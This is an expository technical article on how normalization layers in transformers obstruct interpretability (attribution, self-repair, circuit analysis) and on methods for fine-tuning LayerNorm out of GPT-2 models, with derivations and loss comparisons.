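# Removing or replacing normalization layers to simplify transformer interpretability

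## What does normalization do in a transformer, and why does it get in the way of interpretability?

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between the tokens' vectors, followed by an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use as a standard test subject, has 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers.

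Each of the two layers computes an update from the vector and adds it back in, so the vector at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

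Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts that a person can understand, relies heavily on this running sum. If the logits were just the unembedding $W_U$ applied to a sum of contributions, they would split exactly into one term per contribution. A researcher could then see what each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer) contributed to the answer. But standard transformers put a normalization layer between the residual stream and the weights that take it as input.

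### Where the layers sit and what they compute

The usual arrangement is pre-norm. With $f$ standing for an attention or MLP layer, each step of the model computes

$$y = x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)),$$

and one more normalization layer comes after the last block, just before the unembedding. GPT-2 Small therefore has 25 of them: two in each of 12 blocks and the final one. The original transformer of 2017 instead normalized after each addition, $y = \mathrm{Norm}(x + f(x))$. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, explain that this post-norm design had exploding gradients, which made training unstable, and that pre-norm became the standard for that reason. There are exceptions among recent models. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each layer, while OLMo 2 has dropped the normalization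 of the input and kept only that of the output.

Two formulas cover almost all of these models. For a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon},$$

and RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

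The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, the same for every token, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant (about $10^{-5}$) that prevents division by zero. The model computes $\mu$ and the normalization scale $\sigma$ separately for every token at every normalization layer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the choice of all modern language models.

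Normalization layers keep activations and gradients at a workable size, which makes deep models faster and more stable to train. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream's vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that normalization shrinks the spread of those lengths by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

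Gupta and colleagues show that subtracting the mean removes the part of $x$ along the all-ones vector $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Dividing by $\sigma$ then scales what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$. So if an earlier layer doubled the whole residual stream, the next layer would receive the same input, apart from a tiny difference due to $\epsilon$.

### What folds into the weights and what does not

Most of LayerNorm is harmless to an analyst. Suppose the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$ and adding a bias $c$. Subtracting the mean is itself a fixed matrix, $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$, and multiplying by the gain is a diagonal matrix. Writing out the product gives

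$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right) + c \;=\; \underbrace{W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P}_{\text{new weights}}\;\frac{x}{\sigma} \;+\; \underbrace{W\beta + c}_{\text{new bias}}.$$

A researcher can compute the new weights and the new bias once, store them in place of the old ones, and get a model with identical outputs. This is folding. It disposes of the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias, and leaves only the division by $\sigma$. After folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm pose the same problem. (They may not differ much before it either: in the seven models that Gupta and colleagues examined, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, the residual stream had on average almost no component along the all-ones vector, even where the architecture did nothing to remove it.)

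The division by $\sigma$ generally can't be folded into the weights because $\sigma$ depends on $x$. Batch normalization, an older method common in image models, can be folded completely because it takes its statistics from many examples during training and then uses fixed values when the model runs. Elhage and colleagues point out one exception for LayerNorm. In their small models, the input to the first attention layer depends only on which token it is, so one can normalize the whole embedding table in advance and drop that LayerNorm. Everywhere else, the components that read the residual stream receive it divided by a number that varies from token to token.

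Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, sorts the resulting complaints of interpretability researchers into three groups.

### Directions do not map linearly to logits

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one component, say an attention head with output $c$, contributed to a logit. One way is to subtract $c$ from the final residual stream $r$, change nothing else, and record how far the logit falls. This is the direct effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it as

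$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{Norm}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{Norm}(r-c)\,W_U.$$

The other way is direct logit attribution (DLA), which keeps the $\sigma$ of the intact run and sends $c$ through the unembedding alone. With the folding done, that is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c}{\sigma(r)}\,W_U.$$

Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes little compute, and its values for all components add up to the logit, apart from a constant bias. The DLA value of a component $c$ would equal the direct effect on the logit of removing $c$ if the normalization scale $\sigma$ stayed the same, but removing $c$ generally changes $\sigma$.

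A model with two-dimensional vectors and RMSNorm shows how direct logit attribution (DLA) can differ from a component's actual direct effect. Component $a$ writes $(3,0)$ and component $b$ writes $(0,4)$, so the residual stream is $(3,4)$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.54$. A logit equal to the normalized second coordinate is $4/3.54 = 1.13$. DLA assigns $a$ no contribution to this logit, since $a$ wrote nothing into that coordinate. But removing $a$ changes the stream to $(0,4)$, which lowers $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{16/2} = 2.83$ and raises the logit to $4/2.83 = 1.41$. The direct effect of $a$ is therefore $1.13 - 1.41 = -0.28$, entirely because $a$ makes the vector longer and so increases $\sigma$.

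Using gradients leads to yet another answer. Nanda (2023) shows in *Attribution Patching* that the derivative of a normalization step is zero along the residual stream's own direction, because lengthening the vector does not change the normalized output. In the example, multiplying each component by the gradient of the logit therefore yields two values that sum to zero.

| Component | DLA | Direct effect | Gradient × contribution |
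|---|---|---|---|
| $a = (3,0)$ | 0 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| $b = (0,4)$ | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.41 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0 |

Only the DLA column adds up to the actual logit, and it is also the column that misses the influence of $a$ altogether.

This matters for attribution patching, the method Nanda was testing, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation from one prompt's run into another's without rerunning the model for every swap. He expected it to be nearly perfect for the residual stream close to the output, where little nonlinearity remains, but reported that LayerNorm "completely breaks things" there. He found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of a single head. He explained that two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal unless something correlates them, and a small orthogonal change barely affects the length. Anthropic's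 *Circuits Updates* (2023) cited the episode as another reason interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm.

Head outputs do correlate with the rest of the stream, though, and the effect on them is visible in real models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when a researcher ablates a head, meaning replaces its output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on unrelated text. If nothing after the head reacts except the final normalization, the logit of the correct token changes by

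$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the scales before and after. (They use the phrase "direct effect" for the frozen-scale quantity, DLA in the terms above.) In the two-component example the second term is zero and the first is $(3.54/2.83 - 1)\times 1.13 = 0.28$, the rise already found.

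They then ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M over a million tokens, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head mattered most by DLA. The scale $\sigma$ shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. A smaller $\sigma$ amplifies every remaining contribution, so the model appears to repair part of the damage even if no other component changes its output. They estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of such self-repair. Baroni and colleagues later compared DLA with the direct effect for every head of GPT-2 Small and found an average error about half the size of the effect.

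### Every component touches every later one

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that explains a particular behavior. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. Nanda doubts that one can always say where a circuit begins or ends, but the concept is useful only if most connections in the model are absent or negligible.

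Normalization makes that harder. The squared scale is proportional to the squared length of the sum of all contributions so far, so it depends on the size of each contribution and the overlap between every pair. A head can write into a direction that a later layer's weights ignore and still change what that layer receives, just as $a$ changed the reading of $b$. Strictly speaking, every component therefore connects to nearly every component downstream of it.

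Elhage and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they expanded small attention-only transformers into separate paths from input token to logit. Each path is a product of weight matrices that researchers can study on its own. Dividing by $\sigma$ scales each path by a factor that varies from token to token. Paths through the same normalization layers share this factor and remain comparable, but researchers cannot easily tell which of two paths matters more when they pass through different normalization layers.

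The size of this interference depends on the question. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured it for backup heads, which take over in GPT-2 Small when the name mover heads are ablated. The experiment recorded the mean and scale at every LayerNorm in the intact model, then reran the ablated model with those values fixed. The known backup heads kept 81% of their growth with the scale fixed, so their response is mostly real. The other heads' average growth was about zero when the scale could change but clearly negative when it was fixed, which means rescaling had been hiding a decline. Fixing the scale also made the backup heads easier to distinguish from the rest, raising the AUC (where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance) from 0.941 to 0.983.

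### Nobody knew whether the layers compute something

Dividing by $\sigma$ is a nonlinear operation, so a network can use it to compute. Winsor (2022), in *Re-examining LayerNorm*, trained toy networks in which normalization was the only nonlinearity. One with layers three units wide learned to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. A deeper one nearly separated the pieces of a sphere cut into eight parts with alternating labels. Such networks can also learn to classify MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Shifting the data before normalizing acts roughly like taking an absolute value. For example, it can group very hot and very cold temperatures together and separate them from ordinary ones.

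Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that for any $m$ data points with any assignment of labels, some network made only of linear layers and LayerNorm classifies all of them correctly. The network has three neurons per layer and a number of LayerNorm layers proportional to $m$. Yang and colleagues describe how the designer of a hand-built transformer can compare two numbers by subtracting them and using LayerNorm to amplify a tiny difference to plus or minus one.

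These results establish what normalization could do, but there was little evidence about what it does in a language model, where MLP layers and attention also provide nonlinearity. Heimersheim cites one proposal that large models use the final normalization to regulate how confident their predictions are.

### Freeze, remove or replace

Researchers have responded in three ways. The oldest is to freeze the scale, which means running the model normally, recording $\sigma$, and treating it as a constant during the analysis. DLA does this at the final layer, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* did it throughout GPT-2 Small. Freezing requires no extra work and leaves the model unchanged, but the resulting description of the model is only approximate. Nanda considers it principled if the model does not use normalization for computation and "pretty broken" if it does, so the third complaint matters most.

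A second response changes the model so that the description becomes exact. Training a large model without normalization from the start is hard, and Baroni and colleagues expect it to work only for small models. Both they and Heimersheim therefore took trained GPT-2 models, replaced each $\sigma$ with a fixed number, and fine-tuned the weights to adapt. Each normalization layer then becomes a fixed affine map that can be folded into the adjacent weights. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) makes the transition gradual. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) turned all 25 normalization layers of a GPT-2-sized model into foldable maps to make the model simple enough for a solver to check explanations of its circuits. This raised cross-entropy loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) by 0.0087.

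The remaining option is to replace normalization with an elementwise function, which computes each output coordinate from the matching input coordinate alone. The main example is Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each coordinate with an S-shaped curve, so coordinates can't affect each other through a shared $\sigma$. However, the function is still nonlinear and, unlike division by $\sigma$, introduces a privileged basis.

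A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. The hidden neurons of an MLP layer have one because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to ask what neuron 512 represents. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has none in principle. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so coordinate 512 of the stream need not mean anything in particular. Once the gain and mean subtraction are folded into neighboring weights, division by $\sigma$ still allows such rotations, because they don't change a vector's length. This property is called rotation equivariance. Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately breaks it, because the result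 depends on where the axes lie.

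## How is LayerNorm fine-tuned out of GPT-2, and how much performance is lost?

Until 2024, the only available language transformers without normalization were tiny ones trained that way from the start, such as the four-layer TinyModel. Heimersheim made a larger one from the pretrained GPT-2 Small by replacing each σ with a constant and fine-tuning the model.

He had some reason to expect it to work, because σ in GPT-2 does not vary much from token to token. A constant $\bar\sigma$ gives the next layer a vector of length $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma/\bar\sigma$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, so if a token's σ is 5% above the constant, its vector is only 5% too long. But σ tends to be much larger for the first token of a sequence and for the end-of-text token, which separates documents.

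Even so, replacing σ everywhere at once broke the model. The loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20, and further training did not fix this. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a much lower loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8.

Removing one layer at a time worked. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the blog post that preceded his paper, Heimersheim reports that the loss typically jumped from about 3.0 to 3.5, or sometimes to 5, after each removal, then returned to between 3.0 and 3.1 within 10 to 100 training steps. When he changed too much at once, the loss jumped to around 8 and usually never recovered.

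### The order of removal in GPT-2 Small

Each attention head uses its normalized input to compute queries and keys, which determine the tokens it attends to, and values, which hold the information it moves. Heimersheim gave the queries and keys one copy of the LayerNorm and the values another, and removed the copies at different times. GPT-2 Small's 25 normalization layers therefore required 37 removals, three in each of the 12 blocks plus the final layer.

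In the best of his five runs, he trained the intact model for 200 steps and then removed the LayerNorm before each MLP layer, one block every 20 steps. He next removed the LayerNorm copies for the queries and keys at the same rate, then the copies for the values at one block every 30 steps. He removed the final LayerNorm at step 1,040. He used a second, larger constant for the first token throughout, and also for end-of-text tokens in the value path.

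A layer with two constants can't be folded into fixed weights, because which constant it applies depends on the token's identity and position. So he also removed the second constant, for end-of-text tokens at step 1,060 and for first tokens at step 1,160, and ended the run at step 1,200. Each step used 491,520 tokens. A typical run of about 1,000 steps used 500 million tokens and took two hours on a single A100 GPU.

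He arrived at this order by trial and error. In one run he removed the final LayerNorm first, and after 400 more steps the loss had only come down to 3.138, although that run also lacked the initial steps with all layers intact. Changing the order of the blocks affected the loss along the way, but the final loss was about the same. The value path was the hardest part, and he managed it only after adding the special constant for end-of-text tokens. He was not sure why this constant helped, since he had measured it on first tokens and it should not fit end-of-text tokens especially well. Perhaps any large number would have worked.

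Heimersheim tested the resulting model on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data that he had also used for fine-tuning, and on The Pile, a broader collection that includes code, papers and legal documents. He also used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a short passage.

| GPT-2 Small | Loss, OpenWebText | Loss, The Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
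|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Vanilla fine-tuned, 1,200 steps | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| LayerNorm-free, 1,200 steps | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

The control is the vanilla fine-tuned model, which kept LayerNorm and was trained for the same number of steps with the same learning-rate schedule. Removing LayerNorm raised loss by 0.034 on OpenWebText and 0.050 on The Pile compared with this control. The half-point drop that Heimersheim reports on HellaSwag is also relative to the control; the original GPT-2 Small scored almost the same as the LayerNorm-free model. HellaSwag is a weak test of these differences because guessing gets 25% and, with about 10,000 questions, each score has a sampling error of about half a point.

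Heimersheim used DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and amount of training data, to put the loss gap of 0.05 in context. He estimated that it is roughly equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters at the same compute budget. (OpenAI first gave GPT-2 Small's size as 117 million parameters; the usual count now is 124 million.) He considers that a significant loss by modern standards and does not expect anyone to remove LayerNorm from a production model. He wanted to give interpretability researchers a model to study in place of GPT-2 Small.

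He released the model in a form that standard software could load. According to the *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the file still contains LayerNorm blocks, but with the constant ε set to $10^{12}$ and the gain set to $10^6$. Since $\sqrt{\mathrm{variance} + 10^{12}}$ is practically $10^6$ for any variance the model produces, the gain cancels the division and σ has no effect. The final LayerNorm's gain and bias could not be folded into other weights in the standard format, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and has no output bias. That layer therefore stays in the file as a fixed affine map.

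### What had to change for the larger models

Baroni and colleagues, a group that includes Heimersheim, report that an early version of their protocol worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and XL (1.5 billion), where the gradients exploded.

One problem was that Heimersheim had measured his constants in advance, on 16 prompts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and σ drifts with them, so each constant was out of date by the time its layer was switched, and the switch abruptly changed the next layer's input. First tokens were another problem because their residual stream vectors in an ordinary GPT-2 have nearly ten times the norm of other tokens' vectors. They had a special constant, and removing it at the end of a run nearly always caused a loss spike from which the model did not recover.

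The revised method uses one constant for all tokens. It replaces LayerNorm with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta,$$

which differs from LayerNorm only in that $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number. The procedure runs as follows, with the step numbers for GPT-2 Small and, in parentheses, for XL:

1. Fine-tune the intact model on OpenWebText for 20 steps (50).
2. At every training step, compute the average σ over all tokens of the batch for each LayerNorm still in place. On Large and XL, keep a moving average over recent batches, because a single batch is too small to give a reliable value.
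3. Replace the LayerNorm before the first block's MLP layer with FakeLN, setting $\bar\sigma$ to the latest average. Do not update it again.
4. Train for 2 steps (4), do the same in the next block, and continue to the last block.
5. Repeat this for the query/key copies with the same gaps, then for the value copies with gaps of 3 steps (6).
6. Remove the final LayerNorm at step 104 (722) and train on to step 300 (800).

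Throughout, an auxiliary loss pushes the tokens' scales together. With $\sigma_t$ for the scale of token $t$ at the final LayerNorm, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the average over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty applies to those tokens too, so the oversized ones get pulled toward the rest. Baroni and colleagues apply it only at the final layer because every residual stream passes through there. Its weight λ runs from 0.1 for Small and Medium down to 0.01 for XL. The auxiliary loss fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, which means that the model soon learned to keep σ similar across positions, and the main loss had fewer spikes than before.

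The process remained unstable. Tuning the learning rate and other settings for GPT-2 Large and XL took a lot of compute, and some runs still failed. The biggest jumps in loss came during removal of the MLP LayerNorms, but exploding gradients were most common in the value path. In some later runs the group could remove all the MLP LayerNorms at once, or all the query/key ones, but it always had to leave gaps between removals of the value ones.

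Neither paper explains why values are so sensitive, but one plausible reason is that attention spreads the error. If the first token's vector is ten times too long, an MLP layer makes a bad update only to that token, while an attention head copies the oversized value to every token that attends to it. In GPT-2, many heads attend heavily to the first token.

### The loss depends on what one compares with

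Baroni and colleagues evaluated every model on three sets of text. One of them, The Pile-filtered, excludes every sequence containing a token that occurs in The Pile but not in OpenWebText. These tokens are mostly tabs, control characters and unusual spaces. The gaps in the last two columns are the LayerNorm-free model's loss minus the loss of either the original or the vanilla fine-tuned model.

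| Model | Text | Original | Vanilla fine-tuned | LayerNorm-free | Gap to original | Gap to vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | −0.021 | +0.067 |
| | The Pile | 2.8450 | 2.8511 | 2.8852 | +0.040 | +0.034 |
| | Pile-filtered | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 | +0.086 | +0.065 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | −0.050 | +0.025 |
| | The Pile | 2.5163 | 2.5752 | 2.6579 | +0.142 | +0.083 |
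| | Pile-filtered | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 | +0.096 | +0.063 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | −0.024 | +0.014 |
| | The Pile | 2.5320 | 2.6233 | 2.7504 | +0.218 | +0.127 |
| | Pile-filtered | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 | +0.081 | +0.009 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | −0.052 | +0.025 |
| | The Pile | 2.4436 | 2.4673 | 130.2197 | +127.8 | +127.8 |
| | Pile-filtered | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

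The extreme value for XL on The Pile comes from three of 10,000 sequences, and XL's median loss there is close to the original model's.

The LayerNorm-free models perform better than the original GPT-2 on OpenWebText and worse everywhere else. Both differences come mainly from fine-tuning on OpenWebText, which adapts any model to that kind of text, rather than from removing LayerNorm. The controls' loss also fell by 0.04 to 0.09 on OpenWebText and rose by 0.01 to 0.07 on The Pile-filtered.

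GPT-2 Large on The Pile-filtered is the clearest case. Its LayerNorm-free version is 0.081 worse than the original, but 0.073 of that gap also appears in the control, a vanilla fine-tuned model, which leaves only 0.009 for the removal of LayerNorm. The control is therefore the right baseline for measuring what LayerNorm contributes, though it is not quite perfect because it had no auxiliary loss. For choosing between the original GPT-2 and the LayerNorm-free version for an experiment, the gap to the original is more relevant because it includes all the effects of fine-tuning.

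Baroni and colleagues report the gap relative to whichever baseline did better, which is the control on OpenWebText and the original on the other two datasets. Their headline figure of +0.03 for XL is 0.0253 rounded up, and both comparisons happen to produce it.

On OpenWebText, GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm gives the correct token about 6.5% less probability than the control does (geometric average), and XL gives it about 2.5% less. XL's smaller gap doesn't show that removal does less damage in larger models, because loss also falls more slowly as models grow, so a small gap in a large model corresponds to many parameters. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that depends on parameter count $N$ is about $406/N^{0.34}$, so XL's gap of 0.025 is equivalent to shrinking it from 1.56 billion parameters to roughly 1.2 billion. That is a reduction of about a fifth, as it is for Small.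 On the unfiltered Pile, the gap to the control grows with size, from 0.034 for Small to 0.127 for Large. Much of this probably comes from tokens that the fine-tuning data never contained, and filtering them out removes noise but also hides a real weakness.

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, contrary to what Baroni and colleagues expected. The LayerNorm-free models and their controls both kept improving, and the gap between them stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that LayerNorm provides a small, lasting benefit that more training cannot replace.

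That may be too strong, because the size of the gap also depends on the fine-tuning recipe. For GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim's slower schedule left a gap half as large on OpenWebText (0.034 against 0.067) but a larger one on The Pile (0.050 against 0.034). *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* fades out all normalization layers together, and its GPT-2 Large without any normalization reached a loss of 2.6230 on OpenWebText, about the same as the control's 2.6240.

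### How far does the result scale?

Heimersheim had worried that LayerNorm might matter more in larger models, or that removing it from them would be much harder. GPT-2 XL has over twelve times as many parameters as Small, so its success answers part of that worry. The amount of data did not grow in step with the model either, as a count of steps and batch sizes shows:

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | GPU-hours |
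|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 157 million | 1.5 |
| Medium | 355 million | 259 million | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 million | 310 million | 8 |
| XL | 1.56 billion | 413 million | 26 |

The number of tokens used to fine-tune LayerNorm out rose by a factor of 2.6, while the number of parameters rose by a factor of 12.6. Baroni and colleagues take this sublinear growth as a sign that removing LayerNorm from larger models is feasible. If the trend held, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 800 million tokens, which is very little.

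But four points are weak evidence of a trend, and the token counts reflect schedules the group chose rather than a measured minimum. They also exclude failed and exploratory runs. At larger sizes, the main obstacle is probably instability rather than data, since instability got worse from Small to XL and nobody has fully explained it.

Baroni and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusion over time. In July 2025 they wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a workshop version that September, they said instead that it is not essential at inference for comparable performance. For the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, they limited this claim to the models they had tested and changed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, but kept the point about sublinear data.

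The experiments show that a GPT-2 model can learn to work without LayerNorm when fine-tuned on a few hundred million tokens, but not that the original model makes no use of it. The original model's performance collapses when LayerNorm's σ is made constant everywhere. Heimersheim acknowledges this but sees the model's easy adaptation as a good sign.

Work on other models has barely begun. In their conference slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as an open question whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". In 2025 they had adapted their method to some Pythia models, which are open research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, but had not finished the work. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a pretrained Llama, Qwen or Gemma model with all of its normalization removed.

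Later successful removals stayed within the same range of model sizes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* used about 1.3 billion tokens on a modified model the size of GPT-2 Small. The largest model fine-tuned with the gated method was GPT-2 XL, and the largest trained from scratch had 30 million parameters.

The nearest thing in a newer large model is a partial removal. *Pangu Light* (2025) concerns Huawei's Pangu models, which apply RMSNorm both to the input of each layer and to its output before adding it to the residual stream. To speed the model up, the developers replaced the output normalization with a constant. They ran a sample of text through the model, averaged the factor by which each of these layers multiplied its input, and absorbed the average into the gain:

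$$\gamma_{\mathrm{new}} = \gamma \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sigma}\right].$$

This is the same idea as FakeLN, except that it averages $1/\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. It is also a much easier case, because the RMSNorm at the input of each layer stays in place and still divides the residual stream by each token's own $\sigma$, so errors in the constants cannot make a later layer's input too long or too short.

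Removing the input normalization as well would require one constant that suits nearly every token. This was fairly easy in GPT-2 because its σ was already steady, except on first and end-of-text tokens. Modern large models often have a few extremely large activations, and the gated-removal experiments did not test whether fixed scales work with them.

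## Can all the layers be faded out together, and why does the last one resist?

Making every LayerNorm in GPT-2 constant at once destroys the model, so Heimersheim and later Baroni and colleagues removed the layers one by one. In *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026, later renamed *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*), Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall found that all the layers can change together if the change is gradual. Their replacement layer, TaperNorm, works for fine-tuning GPT-2 and for training small models from scratch. It is more reliable when the final normalization layer stays in place, and most of their theory is about why.

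### One gate for every layer

TaperNorm mixes two versions of its input. For a model with RMSNorm, it computes

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(x) = g\,\frac{\gamma\odot x}{\sigma} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot x.$$

The first term is ordinary RMSNorm. The second multiplies $x$ by fixed numbers, a constant $c$ for the layer and a learned gain $\tilde\gamma$. All the layers share one gate, $g$. It stays at 1 during warmup, so the model starts out identical to a normal one. Then it falls smoothly to 0, which removes σ from the computation.

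GPT-2's oversized first-token vectors show why a slow change helps. Suppose an ordinary token has σ = 1, the first token has σ = 10, and $c$ = 1. Under normalization, both vectors reach the next layer at the same length. At $g$ = 0.9, the first token's vector arrives 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as long as the other. At $g$ = 0.5 it is 5.5 times as long, and at $g$ = 0 it is 10 times as long. FakeLN, the fixed-scale layer of Baroni and colleagues, makes this change in one step. The gate spreads it over 75 training steps in GPT-2 Small and 650 in GPT-2 XL, so the model can shrink the vector or adapt its weights gradually.

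When the gate starts to move, the two terms should agree as closely as possible. Each layer therefore copies $\gamma$ into $\tilde\gamma$ and chooses the $c$ that minimizes the average squared difference between them,

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\gamma\odot x}{\sigma} - c\,\gamma\odot x\right\|^2.$$

This is a quadratic in $c$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\gamma\odot x\|^2/\sigma\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\gamma\odot x\|^2\big]}.$$

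The training code estimates both averages during the warmup. After that, $c$ stays fixed but $\tilde\gamma$ continues to train. If every token had the same σ, $c$ would be 1/σ. If σ varies and all the gains equal 1, the formula reduces to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]/\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, which gives long vectors more influence than FakeLN's $1/\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$ does.

Once $g$ reaches 0, the layer only multiplies by $c\,\tilde\gamma$, which researchers can fold into the next layer's weights. TaperLN, the version for LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean and adds the bias β, and they can fold both of those operations too.

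### Why the last layer is different

An internal normalization layer sits between the residual stream and a single attention or MLP layer, and the stream bypasses it. The final one sits between the whole stream and the logits, so it determines whether the loss depends on the length of the final vector.

With the final layer in place, the loss does not depend on it. Let $h$ be a token's final residual stream and $L(h)$ its loss. Since normalization cancels the length of its input, $L(\alpha h) = L(h)$ for any positive number α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

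$$\nabla L(h)\cdot h = 0.$$

The gradient has no component along $h$. To first order, then, lengthening $h$ does not reduce the loss, and a small step against the gradient turns $h$ without lengthening it. The missing component along $h$ also made Nanda's attribution patching unreliable near the output.

Now suppose the final layer is gone and the logits are $z = hW_U$, with any fixed scale folded into $W_U$. If the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the correct token is $y$, the radial component of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

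$$\nabla L(h)\cdot h = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y.$$

The sum is the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities. When the correct token has the highest logit, this average is lower than $z_y$. The expression is then negative, so lengthening $h$ reduces the loss.

If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first is correct, the softmax gives it a probability of 0.665, for a loss of 0.408. Doubling $h$ doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the probability to 0.867 and cuts the loss to 0.143. This leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged and adds no information about the text. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth in scale "logit chasing".

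Their claim that cross-entropy encourages unbounded growth is too strong for ordinary text. If the second token had been the correct one, doubling the logits would have raised the loss from 1.408 to 2.143. If the three tokens occur with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, doubling raises the average loss from 0.83 to 0.99. At the original scale, the pushes to grow and shrink the logits cancel exactly. Logits should therefore grow while the model is less confident than its accuracy justifies, or when it has memorized its training data, but inflating them further would not reduce a well-calibrated model's average loss.

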